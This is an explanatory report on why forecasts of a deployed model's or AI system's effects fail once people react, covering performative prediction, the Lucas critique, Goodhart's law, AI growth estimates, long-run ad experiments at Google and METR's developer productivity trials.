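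When the conditions hold, a weak reaction also keeps the stable model close to the optimal one. The distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is an upper limit on how fast the loss changes between similar cases. A developer facing a weak reaction can therefore keep retraining and lose little compared with using the optimal model.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, removed the restriction on how people react by letting the developer randomize, as Perdomo had done for calibrated forecasts. In one version, the developer retrains on all the data collected so far, instead of only the latest batch, and then picks at random among the models produced along the way. With a suitable loss, this mixture of models is stable on average, even if the reaction jumps. Finding a single stable model, by contrast, is computationally hard in general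 once the reaction is stronger than the 2020 threshold. But the stability guarantee compares the mixture with other models only on the data that the mixture produced, so it does not rule out that another model would have led to better data.

### Applicants who change their data

People can change the information a model uses, as well as the outcome it predicts. For instance, they might close credit cards before applying for a loan. *Strategic classification* is the study of models whose subjects alter their data to get a better decision. This situation is a special case of performative prediction in which each person weighs the benefits of a change against its downsides.

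In the credit simulation that Perdomo and colleagues ran, an applicant whose true data are x reports the x′ that maximizes

−θx′ − (x′ − x)²/(2ε)

The first term is the benefit of a lower default score, and the second is the burden of making the change, which quadruples when the change doubles. The applicant's best choice is x′ = x − εθ. The applicant alters a piece of information more when the model gives it more weight and when it is easier to alter.

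The simulation started from real credit records of 18,357 people, 45 percent of whom had defaulted. Applicants could alter three of the ten pieces of information about them: how much of their available credit they used, how many credit lines they had open, and how many real estate loans they had. These changes did not affect whether they defaulted. Retraining settled within a few rounds when changes were difficult to make (small ε) and never settled when they were easy enough. The theorem's condition held only at ε = 0.01, but retraining also settled at some higher values, so the condition was stricter than needed for these data.

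The people in this simulation were real, but their reactions came from a formula that was not very realistic. It assumed that every applicant knew the model's exact weights and responded to them perfectly before the next round. Izzo and colleagues point out that few populations consist mostly of data scientists. Most people respond to something simpler, such as a credit score or a rejection letter.

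### How long does the reaction take?

In the 2020 model, the data change to D(θ) after deployment and stay there until the developer deploys something else. The model doesn't specify how long after deployment the change happens, which is the number that matters most to a forecaster. Kehrenberg and colleagues contrast traffic, which may settle within hours after navigation apps start recommending different routes, with lending, where applicants may take years to work out how to respond to a new model.

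Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, gave the model a memory. In their *stateful* version, the next data depend on the current data as well as on the deployed model. One simple case is

dₜ = (1 − δ)dₜ₋₁ + δD(θ)

where dₜ is the data in period t, and δ is the share of people who newly respond to the model in each period, out of those who have not yet done so. If the developer leaves the same model in place, the share who have responded after k periods is 1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ.

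If a tenth of those who have not yet reacted do so each month, 47 percent will have reacted after six months, and it will take 22 months to reach 90 percent. To see how this affects a forecast, suppose a lender's model classifies 80 percent of applicants correctly if nobody has reacted to it and 60 percent if everybody has.

| Months after deployment | Share who have reacted | Applicants classified correctly |
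|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 80% |
| 1 | 10% | 78% |
| 6 | 47% | 71% |
| 12 | 72% | 66% |
| 22 | 90% | 62% |

A forecast that accuracy will be 80 percent, which assumes that behavior stays fixed, is nearly right after one month and badly wrong after two years. A forecast of 60 percent, which assumes that everyone has adapted, is nearly right after two years but 11 points too low at six months. To forecast accuracy on a given date, the lender therefore needs to know δ as well as how people will eventually react.

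The lender might try to estimate δ from the first few months instead of waiting two years. Suppose accuracy falls by 2 points in the first month and 1.8 in the second. The second fall is 90 percent of the first, and if every later fall is 90 percent of the one before, they add up to 2/(1 − 0.9), or 20 points. Izzo and colleagues designed an algorithm that does something similar, using recent deployments to estimate how much of the old behavior carries over from one period to the next, and from this where people's behavior will settle. In a simulation of spammers adapting to a filter, the algorithm found the best long-run filter in only six deployments.

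Real data are noisier, and small measurement errors can greatly change the predicted total. If the lender measured the second month's fall as 1.9 points instead of 1.8, it would predict a total fall of 2/(1 − 0.95), or 40 points, twice the true figure. The calculation also assumes that people keep reacting at the same rate. If the quickest applicants react in the first months and the rest hardly react, the early data will make the long-run effect look larger than it is. If applicants learn tricks from one another, the early data may make the effect look smaller than it is.

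Memory also makes retraining less likely to settle. In an example from Brown and colleagues, the next outcome is 1 + εd + εθ, where d is the current outcome, θ is the model's prediction, and εd is the memory term. Retraining sets the prediction equal to the latest outcome, so each change in the prediction is 2ε times the one before. With ε = 0.6, the changes grow by 20 percent a round. Without the memory term, they would shrink by 40 percent a round.

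Slow reactions can affect some groups more than others. Brown and colleagues adapted the credit simulation so that one third of applicants responded to the current model, another third to the previous one, and the rest to the one before that. Over the first ten rounds, the best-informed group received 2.37 percent more favorable predictions than the worst-informed. When the lender waited for every group to catch up before retraining, the gap was still 2.09 percent. In both cases, the gap later closed.

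Even when a developer knows exactly how people will eventually react to a model, the model that will work best once everyone has adapted is not the best one to use today. A developer who has to learn those reactions from real deployments may need to wait years for each round of data. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no solution to this delay.

### Who leads and who follows?

In the credit simulation, the lender acts first and applicants respond. Game theorists call this a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader commits to a choice and a follower reacts to it. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) showed that the order depends on how often each side updates. If one side updates much more often, the slower side becomes the leader, because its choice stays in place long enough for the other to adjust fully.

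Email spam is one example. If a provider keeps the same filter for months, spammers do best to write messages that get past it. If the provider retrains the filter every couple of hours and spammers change their messages once a week, getting past the current filter helps them little, so they do better to choose messages that will still get through after the provider retrains the filter on them.

Updating quickly can even let the slower side manipulate the faster one. Ride-hailing platforms raise fares almost instantly when drivers become scarce. Some drivers, though far slower to react than the platform, have exploited this by logging off together and returning once fares had risen.

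In some cases, both a firm and the people it makes predictions about do better when the people move first. Zrnic and colleagues analyze a firm that predicts an outcome from information that people can inflate. Suppose the firm uses one piece of information, each true unit of it adds one unit to the outcome, and people can inflate it by up to two units. If the firm commits to a model first, everyone inflates by two units. The firm expects this and gives the information a weight of only 0.2, so people raise their predicted outcome by 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. If people move first, knowing that the firm will retrain, they do best to inflate by one unit. The firm then uses a weight of 0.5, so they raise their predicted outcome by 0.5. The firm also benefits, because its avoidable loss falls from 0.4 to 0.25.

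This result requires people to act as a group. If everyone else inflates by one unit and the firm uses a weight of 0.5, one person who inflates by two gains 1.0 and barely affects the model. If many people reasoned this way, they would stop holding back. Drivers who coordinate can lead a platform, but thousands of separate loan applicants probably cannot. The firm's formula also has no constant term. With one, the firm could subtract the same amount from everyone and cancel the inflation. In a second example, only people with the unfavorable outcome inflate their data, so subtracting the same amount from everyone would not correct for it. In that example too, neither side did worse when the people led.

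The paper's experiments are simulations in which the slower side updated 50,000 times, which would take more than 900 years at one update a week. But the basic point does not depend on such long runs. A forecast of how people will react to a model should include how often its owner will change it.

### What have researchers measured?

Most results about performative prediction are proofs or simulations. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has recorded a distribution map in the real world by deploying a series of models and collecting the data that followed each. Such a study would cover only the models it tried, could be expensive or unethical, and would take a long time if people react slowly. Researchers usually take a real data set and add an invented reaction, as in the credit simulation. Brown and colleagues say there is no clear way to verify in practice that people react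 according to a fixed rule, or how sensitive that rule is. They recommend reading their theorems as conditional statements.

Records from a deployed model often cannot show how its predictions change outcomes. If a school uses one model to decide who gets extra help, all students with the same record receive the same prediction, and nobody sees how they would have done with a different one. A cutoff for receiving help offers a way around this, because students just above and just below it are nearly alike but are treated differently. Farina and Perdomo cite an analysis of public schools in Wisconsin, which found that students whose predicted chance of graduating was just low enough to qualify for help were more likely to graduate than students just above the cutoff. The analysis measured a system in actual use, but Farina and Perdomo do not give the size of the difference. The result also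 concerns the school's quick and deliberate reaction to the prediction, not the slower reactions of students and parents.

Random assignment would give clearer evidence. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning predictions to people at random, before anyone trains or deploys a model, and checking whether outcomes differ between the groups. In the simplest case, if a share a of one group and a share b of the other have the outcome, the number of people needed in each group is about

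N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

at the usual 5 percent significance level. To detect a difference between 50 and 60 percent takes about 190 people per group. To detect one between 50 and 51 percent takes about 19,200. These are minimums, since with exactly that many people the test would miss a real difference about half the time.

Slow reactions make the test harder. Suppose the difference will eventually be 10 points, but only 47 percent of people have reacted after six months. The difference at that stage is 4.7 points, and detecting it takes about 870 people per group instead of 190. A small trial that ended then could easily miss an effect that would eventually be large. It would also be wrong to assign some predictions at random, such as which patients are beyond saving.

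Even a successful trial may not show how a model will do elsewhere. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) considers an employment agency that tries out a model in Bavaria before using it across Germany. The model predicts who will be out of work for a long time, and the agency offers those people training. In the worst case, people in the trial react in ways that confirm the predictions, while people in the rest of the country later react in ways that make them wrong. The paper derives limits on how large the resulting error can be and illustrates them with German job-seeker records from 1975 to 2017. The limit rises as the agency sends more people to training, so the agency can be less sure of learning from people when the model changes their lives more.

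## Why do relationships measured before deployment break afterwards?

An employment agency that tests a model in Bavaria has to assume that people in the rest of Germany will later behave like the people in the trial. Economists make a similar assumption when they estimate from past data how spending responds to income and use the estimate to predict the effects of a new policy. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that this assumption usually fails because people made the decisions in the data under one policy and will decide differently under another. This argument is known as the *Lucas critique*.

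The method that Lucas criticized describes the economy with an equation of the form

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ)

In this equation, y is the state of the economy, x represents outside influences such as taxes, and ε represents random shocks. The numbers in θ measure how strongly people respond, for example what share of an extra dollar households spend. To compare two policies, an economist uses a different path of x for each and keeps θ fixed. Lucas objected that θ summarizes people's decision rules, which depend on what they expect the government to do. If λ is the government's policy rule, then θ is a function of it, θ(λ), and an economist who changes λ has to change θ as well.

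A *structural relationship* is one that stays the same when policy or technology changes. Lucas thought that few of the relationships in the forecasting models of his day were structural. *Criticizing the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, 2015) traces this worry to the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch, who raised it under the name "autonomy" when econometrics was a young field. Lucas wrote about governments, but his reasoning applies to anything that people take into account when they plan. That includes a new AI system, which can change what their work sells for and which skills are worth learning.

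### The Phillips curve in numbers

Lucas's most influential example was the Phillips curve, the tendency of inflation to be high when unemployment is low. Many economists in the 1960s thought a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting somewhat higher inflation.

Take an invented country whose sustainable unemployment rate, the lowest it can maintain without inflation rising, is 5 percent. Suppose that

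inflation = expected inflation + 0.5 × (5 − unemployment)

In an economy where inflation has averaged 2 percent for decades and everyone has expected 2 percent, an economist who fits a line to the records will find that inflation equals 2 + 0.5 × (5 − unemployment). The 2 in this equation is there only because people expect 2 percent inflation, though it looks like a fixed feature of the economy.

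Now the government holds unemployment at 4 percent, one point below the sustainable rate. The fitted line gives a forecast of 2.5 percent inflation in every future year. If people expect each year whatever inflation was the year before, this happens instead:

| Year | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Forecast from the old line | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0 |
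| 2 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 0.5 |
| 5 | 4.0% | 4.5% | 2.5% | 2.0 |
| 10 | 6.5% | 7.0% | 2.5% | 4.5 |

The forecast is exactly right in the first year, but inflation then rises by half a point every year, so the same equation is useless at a horizon of ten years. More data from the old period would not have helped, because people's expectations hardly changed then.

Lucas's own version of the curve has the slope changing as well. He imagined sellers who see the price of their own goods but not the prices everywhere else. When bread starts to fetch more, a baker can't tell whether customers want more bread, which is a reason to bake more, or whether all prices are rising, which is not. The baker treats as genuine demand a share of the unexpected rise equal to

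τ² / (σ² + τ²)

where τ² is the variance of individual prices around the general level and σ² is the variance of the general level itself. If the two are equal, the share is one half. If a new policy makes σ² three times as large as τ², the share drops to a quarter, so the same burst of inflation brings out half as much extra bread. A permanently higher inflation rate, once everyone expects it, brings out none.

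Whether people expect last year's inflation to continue also depends on policy. Econbrowser's *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* (2026) reports that professional forecasters' long-run expectations for American inflation have stayed between 2.2 and 2.5 percent since the mid-1990s, rising only to 2.5 percent even during the inflation of 2022. The article attributes the earlier fall in expectations to inflation targeting, which people had come to believe in. If people in the invented country were equally confident that inflation would return to 2 percent, the old line would still forecast well. But if their government used that confidence to hold unemployment down for ten years, they would have good reason to lose it.

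The 1970s illustrate the Lucas critique well, but they are weaker evidence for it than textbook histories imply. American inflation reached 12 percent in December 1974, unemployment was about 9 percent soon afterwards, and the Phillips curve seemed to have vanished from the data. The economists whose models Lucas attacked did not accept that changed behavior was the cause. According to Goutsmedt and colleagues, they looked for effects of the changes in policy and generally concluded that something else was responsible.

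### Early errors and late errors

Lucas called the forecasters' success "unquestioned" and attributed it to their habit of ignoring old data, re-estimating their equations often, and shifting a forecast up or down by the size of recent errors. In the example above, an economist who added last year's error to this year's forecast would never be off by more than half a point.

One can describe this practice by letting θ change randomly by a small amount each year. Random steps partly cancel, so the typical drift grows with the square root of time. If the slope starts at 0.5 and typically drifts by 0.05 in one year, it will typically drift by 0.25, or half its original value, over 25 years. Accurate forecasts for next year are therefore not evidence that the same model will be accurate 25 years ahead. Lucas suspected that much of the real drift was systematic rather than random, because people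 were adapting to new conditions. He warned that a forecaster who ignored this would make large errors over long horizons.

Some errors appear immediately, though. In Lucas's example, the government imposes an income tax surcharge and announces that it is temporary. People who know it will soon end keep up their spending, so the share of after-tax income they spend jumps at once.

An early forecast error can even shrink over time. Suppose a government promises everyone an extra $1,000 a year for life, and people who trust the promise spend the full amount each year from the start. An equation fitted to years when incomes fluctuated would treat the first payments as probably temporary. With invented but reasonable weights, it would predict extra spending of $335 in the first year, $840 in the fifth and $973 in the tenth, so its error would fall from $665 in the first year to $27 in the tenth.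 Whether a forecast that assumes fixed behavior fails early or late depends on when people learn of the change and how soon they can act on it.

Expectations about how long a change will last can matter as much as the change itself. Lucas calculated that an investment tax credit that was available for an average of one year and then unavailable for an average of five could stimulate investment about 4.5 times as much as a credit that firms thought permanent. Firms would hurry to use the temporary credit before it ended. AI may have the opposite effect, because a firm that expects next year's system to be much better and cheaper has reason to put off buying this year's.

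### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Two better-known laws resemble the Lucas critique but concern measures used as targets. *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone relies on it to control an outcome. *Campbell's law*, named after the social scientist Donald Campbell, holds that the more officials rely on a social indicator to make decisions, the more people will corrupt it and distort the activity it was meant to monitor. The Lucas critique requires only that people change their plans when their circumstances change, so it can apply even when there is no target and nobody cheats.

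Suppose a state finds that people with a certificate in using AI earn 10 percent more than similar people without one.

- If the state makes the course free and many more people take it, employers can fill their vacancies without paying a premium. The old 10 percent came from a market in which certificates were scarce, as the Lucas critique would lead one to expect.
- If the state pays colleges for each certificate, they may recruit students who would have earned more anyway, or make the exam easier. The certificate then says less about what a student learned, which is Goodhart's law.
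- If teachers also drop everything that is not on the exam, the indicator has damaged the education it was meant to track, which is Campbell's law.

All three problems can affect AI benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare their models. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) complain that people design benchmarks as if nobody would react to them. They simulated six developers, an evaluator, a regulator, the media, investors and 51 groups of customers over 40 rounds. Scores drifted away from customers' satisfaction when the benchmarks rewarded a different mix of abilities from the one customers needed and developers also discovered that working toward the benchmark raised their scores faster than working for customers did. Keeping the test questions secret narrowed the gap on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. Dave and colleagues chose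 many of the simulation's settings by hand, and they offer the results as hypotheses to test on real developers.

### What estimates of AI's effects hold fixed

A pre-deployment test measures how a system performs, or how much it helps people, before its general release. Such tests, and job-exposure scores such as the Eloundou ratings or the earlier ones by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, usually hold several things fixed that deployment can change:

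- *Task content.* An exposure score starts from a list of what people in a job do now. If AI drafts the contracts, lawyers may spend their days on negotiation instead, and the old list describes a job that no longer exists. A test of a medical chatbot has the same weakness if patients later ask it about problems they would never have taken to a doctor.
- *Prices.* A score based on time saved is the same whether the AI costs a cent per task or a hundred dollars. It also leaves out how much more of the work customers will order once it gets cheaper.
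- *Skills.* Testers bring the abilities they have on the day. Users may later get better at catching a system's mistakes, or lose the practice they need to catch them.
- *The model itself.* A test describes one version of a product, which its developer may replace within months, and exposure scores go out of date in the same way.

Only the first three are clear cases for the Lucas critique, because they change through the decisions of workers, customers and employers. Lucas noted that technological change also makes estimated relationships drift, but he treated it as a separate cause. The two causes need different remedies. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) argues that exposure scores are claims that need evidence and regular remeasurement. Its own scores come from AI models that have to consult news, research and descriptions of workplaces before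 giving a rating. Remeasurement is a good remedy when a score is outdated because AI has changed, but it helps much less with changes in behavior, since it can record a reaction only after people have begun to react.

Simulations of whole economies can have the same gap. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) concedes that its agents follow fixed rules and that this "invites the Lucas critique". Its simulated people and firms do not invest in anticipation of AI profits or act early to avoid an announced tax. The researchers did let the foreign owner of the AI income choose which country to book it in, and that one reaction forced them to add a rule against tax avoidance to the policy they were studying.

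### Acemoglu's ten-year estimate

Daron Acemoglu's 2024 forecast, the best-known cautious forecast of AI's effect on growth, is an example of a fixed estimate. The published version, *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025), uses a form of Hulten's theorem. Under this theorem, a small improvement in one task raises the economy's productivity by the cost saving in that task times the task's share of the economy. If a task makes up 1 percent of the economy and becomes 10 percent cheaper, productivity rises by 0.1 percent.

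Acemoglu needed three numbers. About 20 percent of American tasks were exposed to AI, according to the Eloundou ratings. Firms would find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those within ten years, a figure taken from a study of computer vision. That makes 4.6 percent of all tasks. In early experiments AI had cut labor costs by an average of 27 percent, and since labor is only a little over half of the cost of a task, the total saving per task was about 14.4 percent. Multiplying gives

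0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

or a gain in total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labor and capital) of about 0.66 percent over the whole decade. The first draft had 0.71 percent. Because the early experiments used tasks that are easy to learn, Acemoglu thought that even this was probably too high and gave a lower figure of about 0.53 percent.

The arithmetic is sound, and Hulten's theorem is a reasonable approximation for changes this small. The calculation's weakness is that it uses AI with roughly the abilities and savings of 2023 and 2024 to reach a conclusion about 2034. Because the three numbers are multiplied together, the gain would be eight times as large, about 5.3 percent, if each turned out twice as large. Models improved greatly within two years of the draft, so by late 2026 the estimate was best read as what the AI of 2024 could contribute, and no longer as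 a forecast for 2034.

Several of the 14 forecasts compared in Cunningham (2025), *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, apply Acemoglu's method or reuse some of its numbers. Not all 14 treat AI as a one-time gain. For example, Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek described a scenario in which AI also speeds up innovation and so permanently raises annual growth by one percentage point. The forecasts range from an extra 0.07 percentage points of growth a year, which is Acemoglu's, to an extra 30. They do not all measure the same thing, but differences in definition explain little of this range.

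Later estimates changed different parts of Acemoglu's calculation. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel kept his formula but chose other values from the same research literature, and got a median of 0.68 points a year, about ten times his estimate. Economists at the OECD added two effects. Savings in one industry lower costs in others, which raises the total, while spending shifts toward industries that AI improves least, which lowers it. They first estimated 0.25 to 0.6 points a year for the United States, then 0.3 to 0.9 in the revised paper, Filippucci, Gal and Schief's *Miracle or Myth?* (2025). In the Penn Wharton Budget Model, the labor saving grows from 25 to 40 percent over several decades, but the model excludes new products and projects only 1.5 percent more output by 2035. Economists at the International Monetary Fund applied Acemoglu's method to Europe but stopped at five years, because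 the method does not capture how a technology transforms an economy over a longer period.

In September 2026, Korinek and colleagues replaced the fixed numbers with scenarios in which five things change each year until 2030: the share of tasks that AI affects, AI's spread, the gain per task, the balance between replacing and assisting workers, and the creation of new tasks for people. Depending on the scenario, GDP in 2030 is 1.6, 8.3 or 32 percent higher than it would be without AI. Only the lowest figure is close to Acemoglu's. Almost all the difference between scenarios appears after 2027, so early data will do little to show which one is right.

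A forecast can assume that AI keeps improving and still predict a small effect. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) discusses a model by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which output is only about 4 percent higher by 2040 because of "weak links", tasks that remain slow and hold up the rest. Suppose AI makes a fifth of all work free, but every product still needs the other four fifths in the same proportion. Output can then rise by at most a quarter, no matter how good AI gets at its fifth. Forecasters who agree on how fast AI will improve can still disagree about how easily people will reorganize production around the slow tasks, which is a question about behavior.

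### Is behavior ever stable enough to measure?

Lucas's followers tried to build models from "deep" parameters, such as people's patience or willingness to take risks, which they expected to survive a change of policy. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?*, replied that whether a relationship survives is a question of fact. A model built from deep parameters may break if it misdescribes how people think, and an older equation may hold up if policy changes only a little or if people actually form their expectations by looking backward.

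Estrella and Fuhrer compared equations in which people look ahead with equations that contain only past values, using American data from 1966 to 1997. They tested whether the equations broke down at known changes in Federal Reserve policy, including the one in October 1979. The backward-looking equations fitted the data far better, explaining 81 percent of the variation in inflation and 90 percent of the variation in output relative to its potential, while the forward-looking ones explained essentially none. Some of the forward-looking models also appeared less stable across the policy changes. These results count against the idea that adding expectations to a model is enough to make it reliable when policy changes. They are less reassuring about AI because, as Estrella and Fuhrer point out, a relationship that survived past shifts may not survive a new kind of shift.

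Hendry (2000), in *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique*, disputes the diagnosis, arguing that forecasts fail badly when the average level of a variable shifts unexpectedly and that changes in how people react do much less damage. He simulated a two-variable economy in which almost every reaction changed sign halfway through 120 periods. Standard tests detected the break less than a quarter of the time. Hendry recommends *robust* rules, which adjust quickly after a shift, such as forecasting that next year will be like this year. He argues that sensible people would also use such rules and have no reason to change them when policy changes, so the Lucas critique would explain little.

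In the Phillips curve example, the same-as-last-year rule misses by only half a point each year if the forecaster keeps updating it. A forecaster who used it at the start to predict inflation ten years ahead would say 2 percent and be off by 5 points, slightly worse than with the old line. Robust rules are good for tracking AI's effects from quarter to quarter but give almost no help with a forecast for 2031. As Hendry acknowledges, his simulation also implies that advice based on old reactions can be wrong while the forecasts still look accurate, because reactions can reverse without the tests detecting it.

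Eric Leeper and Tao Zha defended using old estimates to predict the effects of small policy changes. If a central bank moves interest rates by no more than it often has before, the public has little reason to think that policy has changed, and will go on behaving as usual for some time. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) relies on this defense for its method, and acknowledges that the method would fail if people noticed a systematic departure from past policy. Whether the defense applies depends on how large the direct effect is compared with ordinary variation. Suppose the price of translating a page has typically moved by 5 percent a year. Past data should then predict the response to a 4 percent cut fairly well. But translators and their customers will notice if AI cuts the price by 90 percent, which is 18 times the usual movement.

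Under stricter conditions, past data can predict the effects of larger changes too. In *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, McKay and Wolf (2023) proved that, in a wide class of economic models, economists can predict the effects of a new policy rule from how people responded to surprise changes in policy and to news about future policy. A new rule affects people by changing what they expect policy to be this year, next year and later. An economist who has measured the reaction to news about each of those dates can add the reactions in the right proportions to predict the response to the rule. The models must be linear, so that twice the news produces twice the reaction.

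Almost none of these measurements exist for AI. The German survey that told workers how automatable their jobs were measured one reaction to one piece of information, with no date attached. There is also little reason to expect linearity when a task goes from half to fully automated, since an employer may then stop needing the person. Lucas thought that people's responses become predictable only when they and the forecaster share a view of what is coming. Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults what they expected from AI and got widely varying answers, so for now forecasters cannot assume a shared view.

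### When a fixed-behavior estimate is usable

An estimate that assumes fixed behavior is safest when the forecast is for a date before people can do much about the change, and when they had little advance notice of it. It is also reasonable when the change is small by past standards, or when the data already include people's reactions. For example, the figures of a company that has used a tool for three years reflect how its staff learned to work with it, but not what would happen if every competitor bought the same tool.

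Suppose an accounting firm with 5,000 staff gives an AI assistant to a random 50 of them, who finish their files 20 percent faster than the rest. That result is a good forecast for the next 50 people over the next quarter if the firm keeps the same version of the assistant. To forecast the effect on the whole firm over two years, the forecaster must also estimate at least how the firm will use the spare hours. A forecast for the country's accountants in five years also depends on what clients will pay for an audit once every firm has the assistant, how many people will still train as accountants, and what the assistant will be able to do by then.

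## How do effects on users change with months of use?

The accounting firm's trial measured how much an AI assistant helped 50 people who had just started using it. A year later, the same people might get a different benefit, even if the assistant and the clients stayed the same. Users can change in several ways, some of which would make the early estimate too high and others too low.

- *Novelty* wears off. People try a new tool more often, and on more kinds of work, than they will once it is familiar, so an early estimate of its use or benefit is too high.
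- *Learning* makes an early estimate too low. Users discover what the tool does well and how to ask for it.
- *Reliance* grows as people stop checking the output. They work faster but let more errors through, so an early test understates the time saved and overstates the accuracy.
- *Loss of skill* shows up when the tool fails or is unavailable. A test in the first weeks misses this harm.
- A *changed choice of tasks* means that people take on work they would not have bothered with before. An early test on their old tasks leaves out whatever the new ones are worth. A later measure of hours saved usually counts the new ones as if they were as valuable as the old.

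Loss of skill can also make a tool look better than it is. Suppose an accountant needs 10 hours to finish a file by hand and 8 with an AI assistant, so the assistant saves a fifth of the time. A year later the accountant is out of practice and needs 12 hours by hand, but still 8 with the assistant. A new trial would show a saving of a third, although the accountant is no faster with the assistant than before.

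### How Google measured slow reactions

Some of the best methods for measuring such changes come from online advertising. In an *A/B test*, a company shows version A of a page to some randomly chosen users and version B to others. These tests often last only days, but habits can take months to change. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google studied people who learn to ignore the ads on its search pages ("ads blindness") or to pay them more attention ("ads sightedness").

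Running the same test for longer does not solve the problem, because the immediate effect of version B varies with the season and with other changes to the site, and even a small variation can hide the slow change in users. Hohnhold and colleagues found it "basically impossible" to correct for this variation with statistical models, so they changed the experiment to show both groups the same version after several months. Any difference between the groups in this *post-period* must come from what they had become used to.

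A post-period gives no results until the end, so Google added another comparison. Each day it took a fresh random sample from a large pool of users who normally saw version A, showed them version B for that day only, and compared them with people who had been seeing B all along. Both groups saw the same page that day and differed only in their history. (Google tracked browsers through cookies, the small files that websites store on them, and called the method "cookie-cookie-day".)

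In ten experiments that changed the number or ranking of ads, users' willingness to click moved gradually toward a new level, following roughly exponential curves with a common rate. Brown and colleagues' stateful model produces the same shape, so its assumption of a constant rate of reaction has some support, at least for ads.

An invented example shows how such a curve can reverse a decision. Suppose that extra ads immediately raise total clicks by 5 percent, but that users' willingness to click eventually falls by 8 percent, with 63 percent of that fall coming in the first 60 days. After two weeks, clicks are still 3.3 percent higher than without the extra ads, so a company that tested for only two weeks would add them. But the gain disappears after about 54 days, and in the long run clicks are 3.4 percent lower.

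Google's experiments led it to cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. According to Hohnhold and colleagues, who worked on Google's search ads, the cut was good for both users and the business. They concluded that short tests might support the belief that more ads bring in more money, but that it was misguided in the long run.

These studies usually took about three months each, too slow for everyday decisions. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, therefore built a model that predicts the long-run reaction from things Google could measure quickly, chiefly the relevance of the ads and the quality of the pages they led to. The model worked for many changes to the ads, but they found changes to the user interface much harder to predict. An AI assistant is probably more like a new interface than a few extra ads, so a similar model for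 AI would need its own long experiments before anyone could trust it.

*Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes a method that is easier than running extra experiments, and reports its use on many experiments at Microsoft. The method relies on *difference-in-differences*, which here means checking how the gap between two groups changes over time. If a new feature raises use by 10 percent in its first week and 4 percent in its fourth, researchers using this method attribute the 6-point drop to a change in users. That can be wrong if something else, such as a holiday, changed the feature's effect in the meantime.

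The same designs could be used to study AI at work. A firm could give an assistant to half its staff for six months, then give it to everyone for a week. The difference between the groups that week would show the effect of six months of practice. A week in which nobody had the assistant would show whether the first group had lost any skill. The staff would have to cooperate, though, and METR found that people used to AI may refuse to work without it.

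### METR's two experiments with developers

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied 16 developers who completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025. The tasks were real bug reports and feature requests that took about two hours on average. They came from large open-source projects (whose code anyone can read and help write) that the developers had worked on for an average of five years. After a developer listed a task, a simulated coin flip decided whether AI was allowed. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

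Before the coin flip, the developers forecast that AI would cut the time per task by 24 percent. Economics experts predicted a cut of 39 percent, and machine learning experts predicted 38 percent. But tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed. (The raw averages differed by 34 percent, but chance had put slightly harder tasks in the AI group, and the analysis corrected for this.) Even afterwards, the developers believed that AI had saved them 20 percent of their time. Their estimates of how long each task would take correlated fairly well with the actual times, so they misjudged only the effect of AI.

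Screen recordings give some idea of where the time went. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. They accepted less than 44 percent of what the AI generated, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. AI slowed them more on tasks they knew well. Becker and colleagues did not claim the result would hold for small new projects or unfamiliar code, where they thought AI might save a lot of time.

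AI slowed the 44 percent of developers who had used Cursor before by about as much as it slowed the others, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. This is evidence against the idea that the developers only needed a little more practice. It is little help in judging whether they would improve over months, since someone who uses a tool for ten hours a week reaches 50 hours in five weeks. Comparisons between subgroups are also weak with only 16 developers.

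METR began a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the data had become unreliable.

| | Early 2025 | Late 2025, returning developers | Late 2025, new developers |
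|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Pay per hour | $150 | $50 | $50 |
| Change in time per task with AI | +19% | −18% | −4% |
| Confidence interval | +2% to +39% | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so the data are consistent with AI making no difference. Even if the change from 19 percent more time to 18 percent less is real, the experiment cannot show how much of it came from learning. The returning developers had more practice, but they also had better models and *agents*, AI programs that carry out a task over many steps by themselves.

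METR (2026) reports that a growing share of developers said they would not want to do half of their work without AI, and some declined to take part. Participants could choose which tasks to submit, and between 30 and 50 percent said they had held some back because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber.

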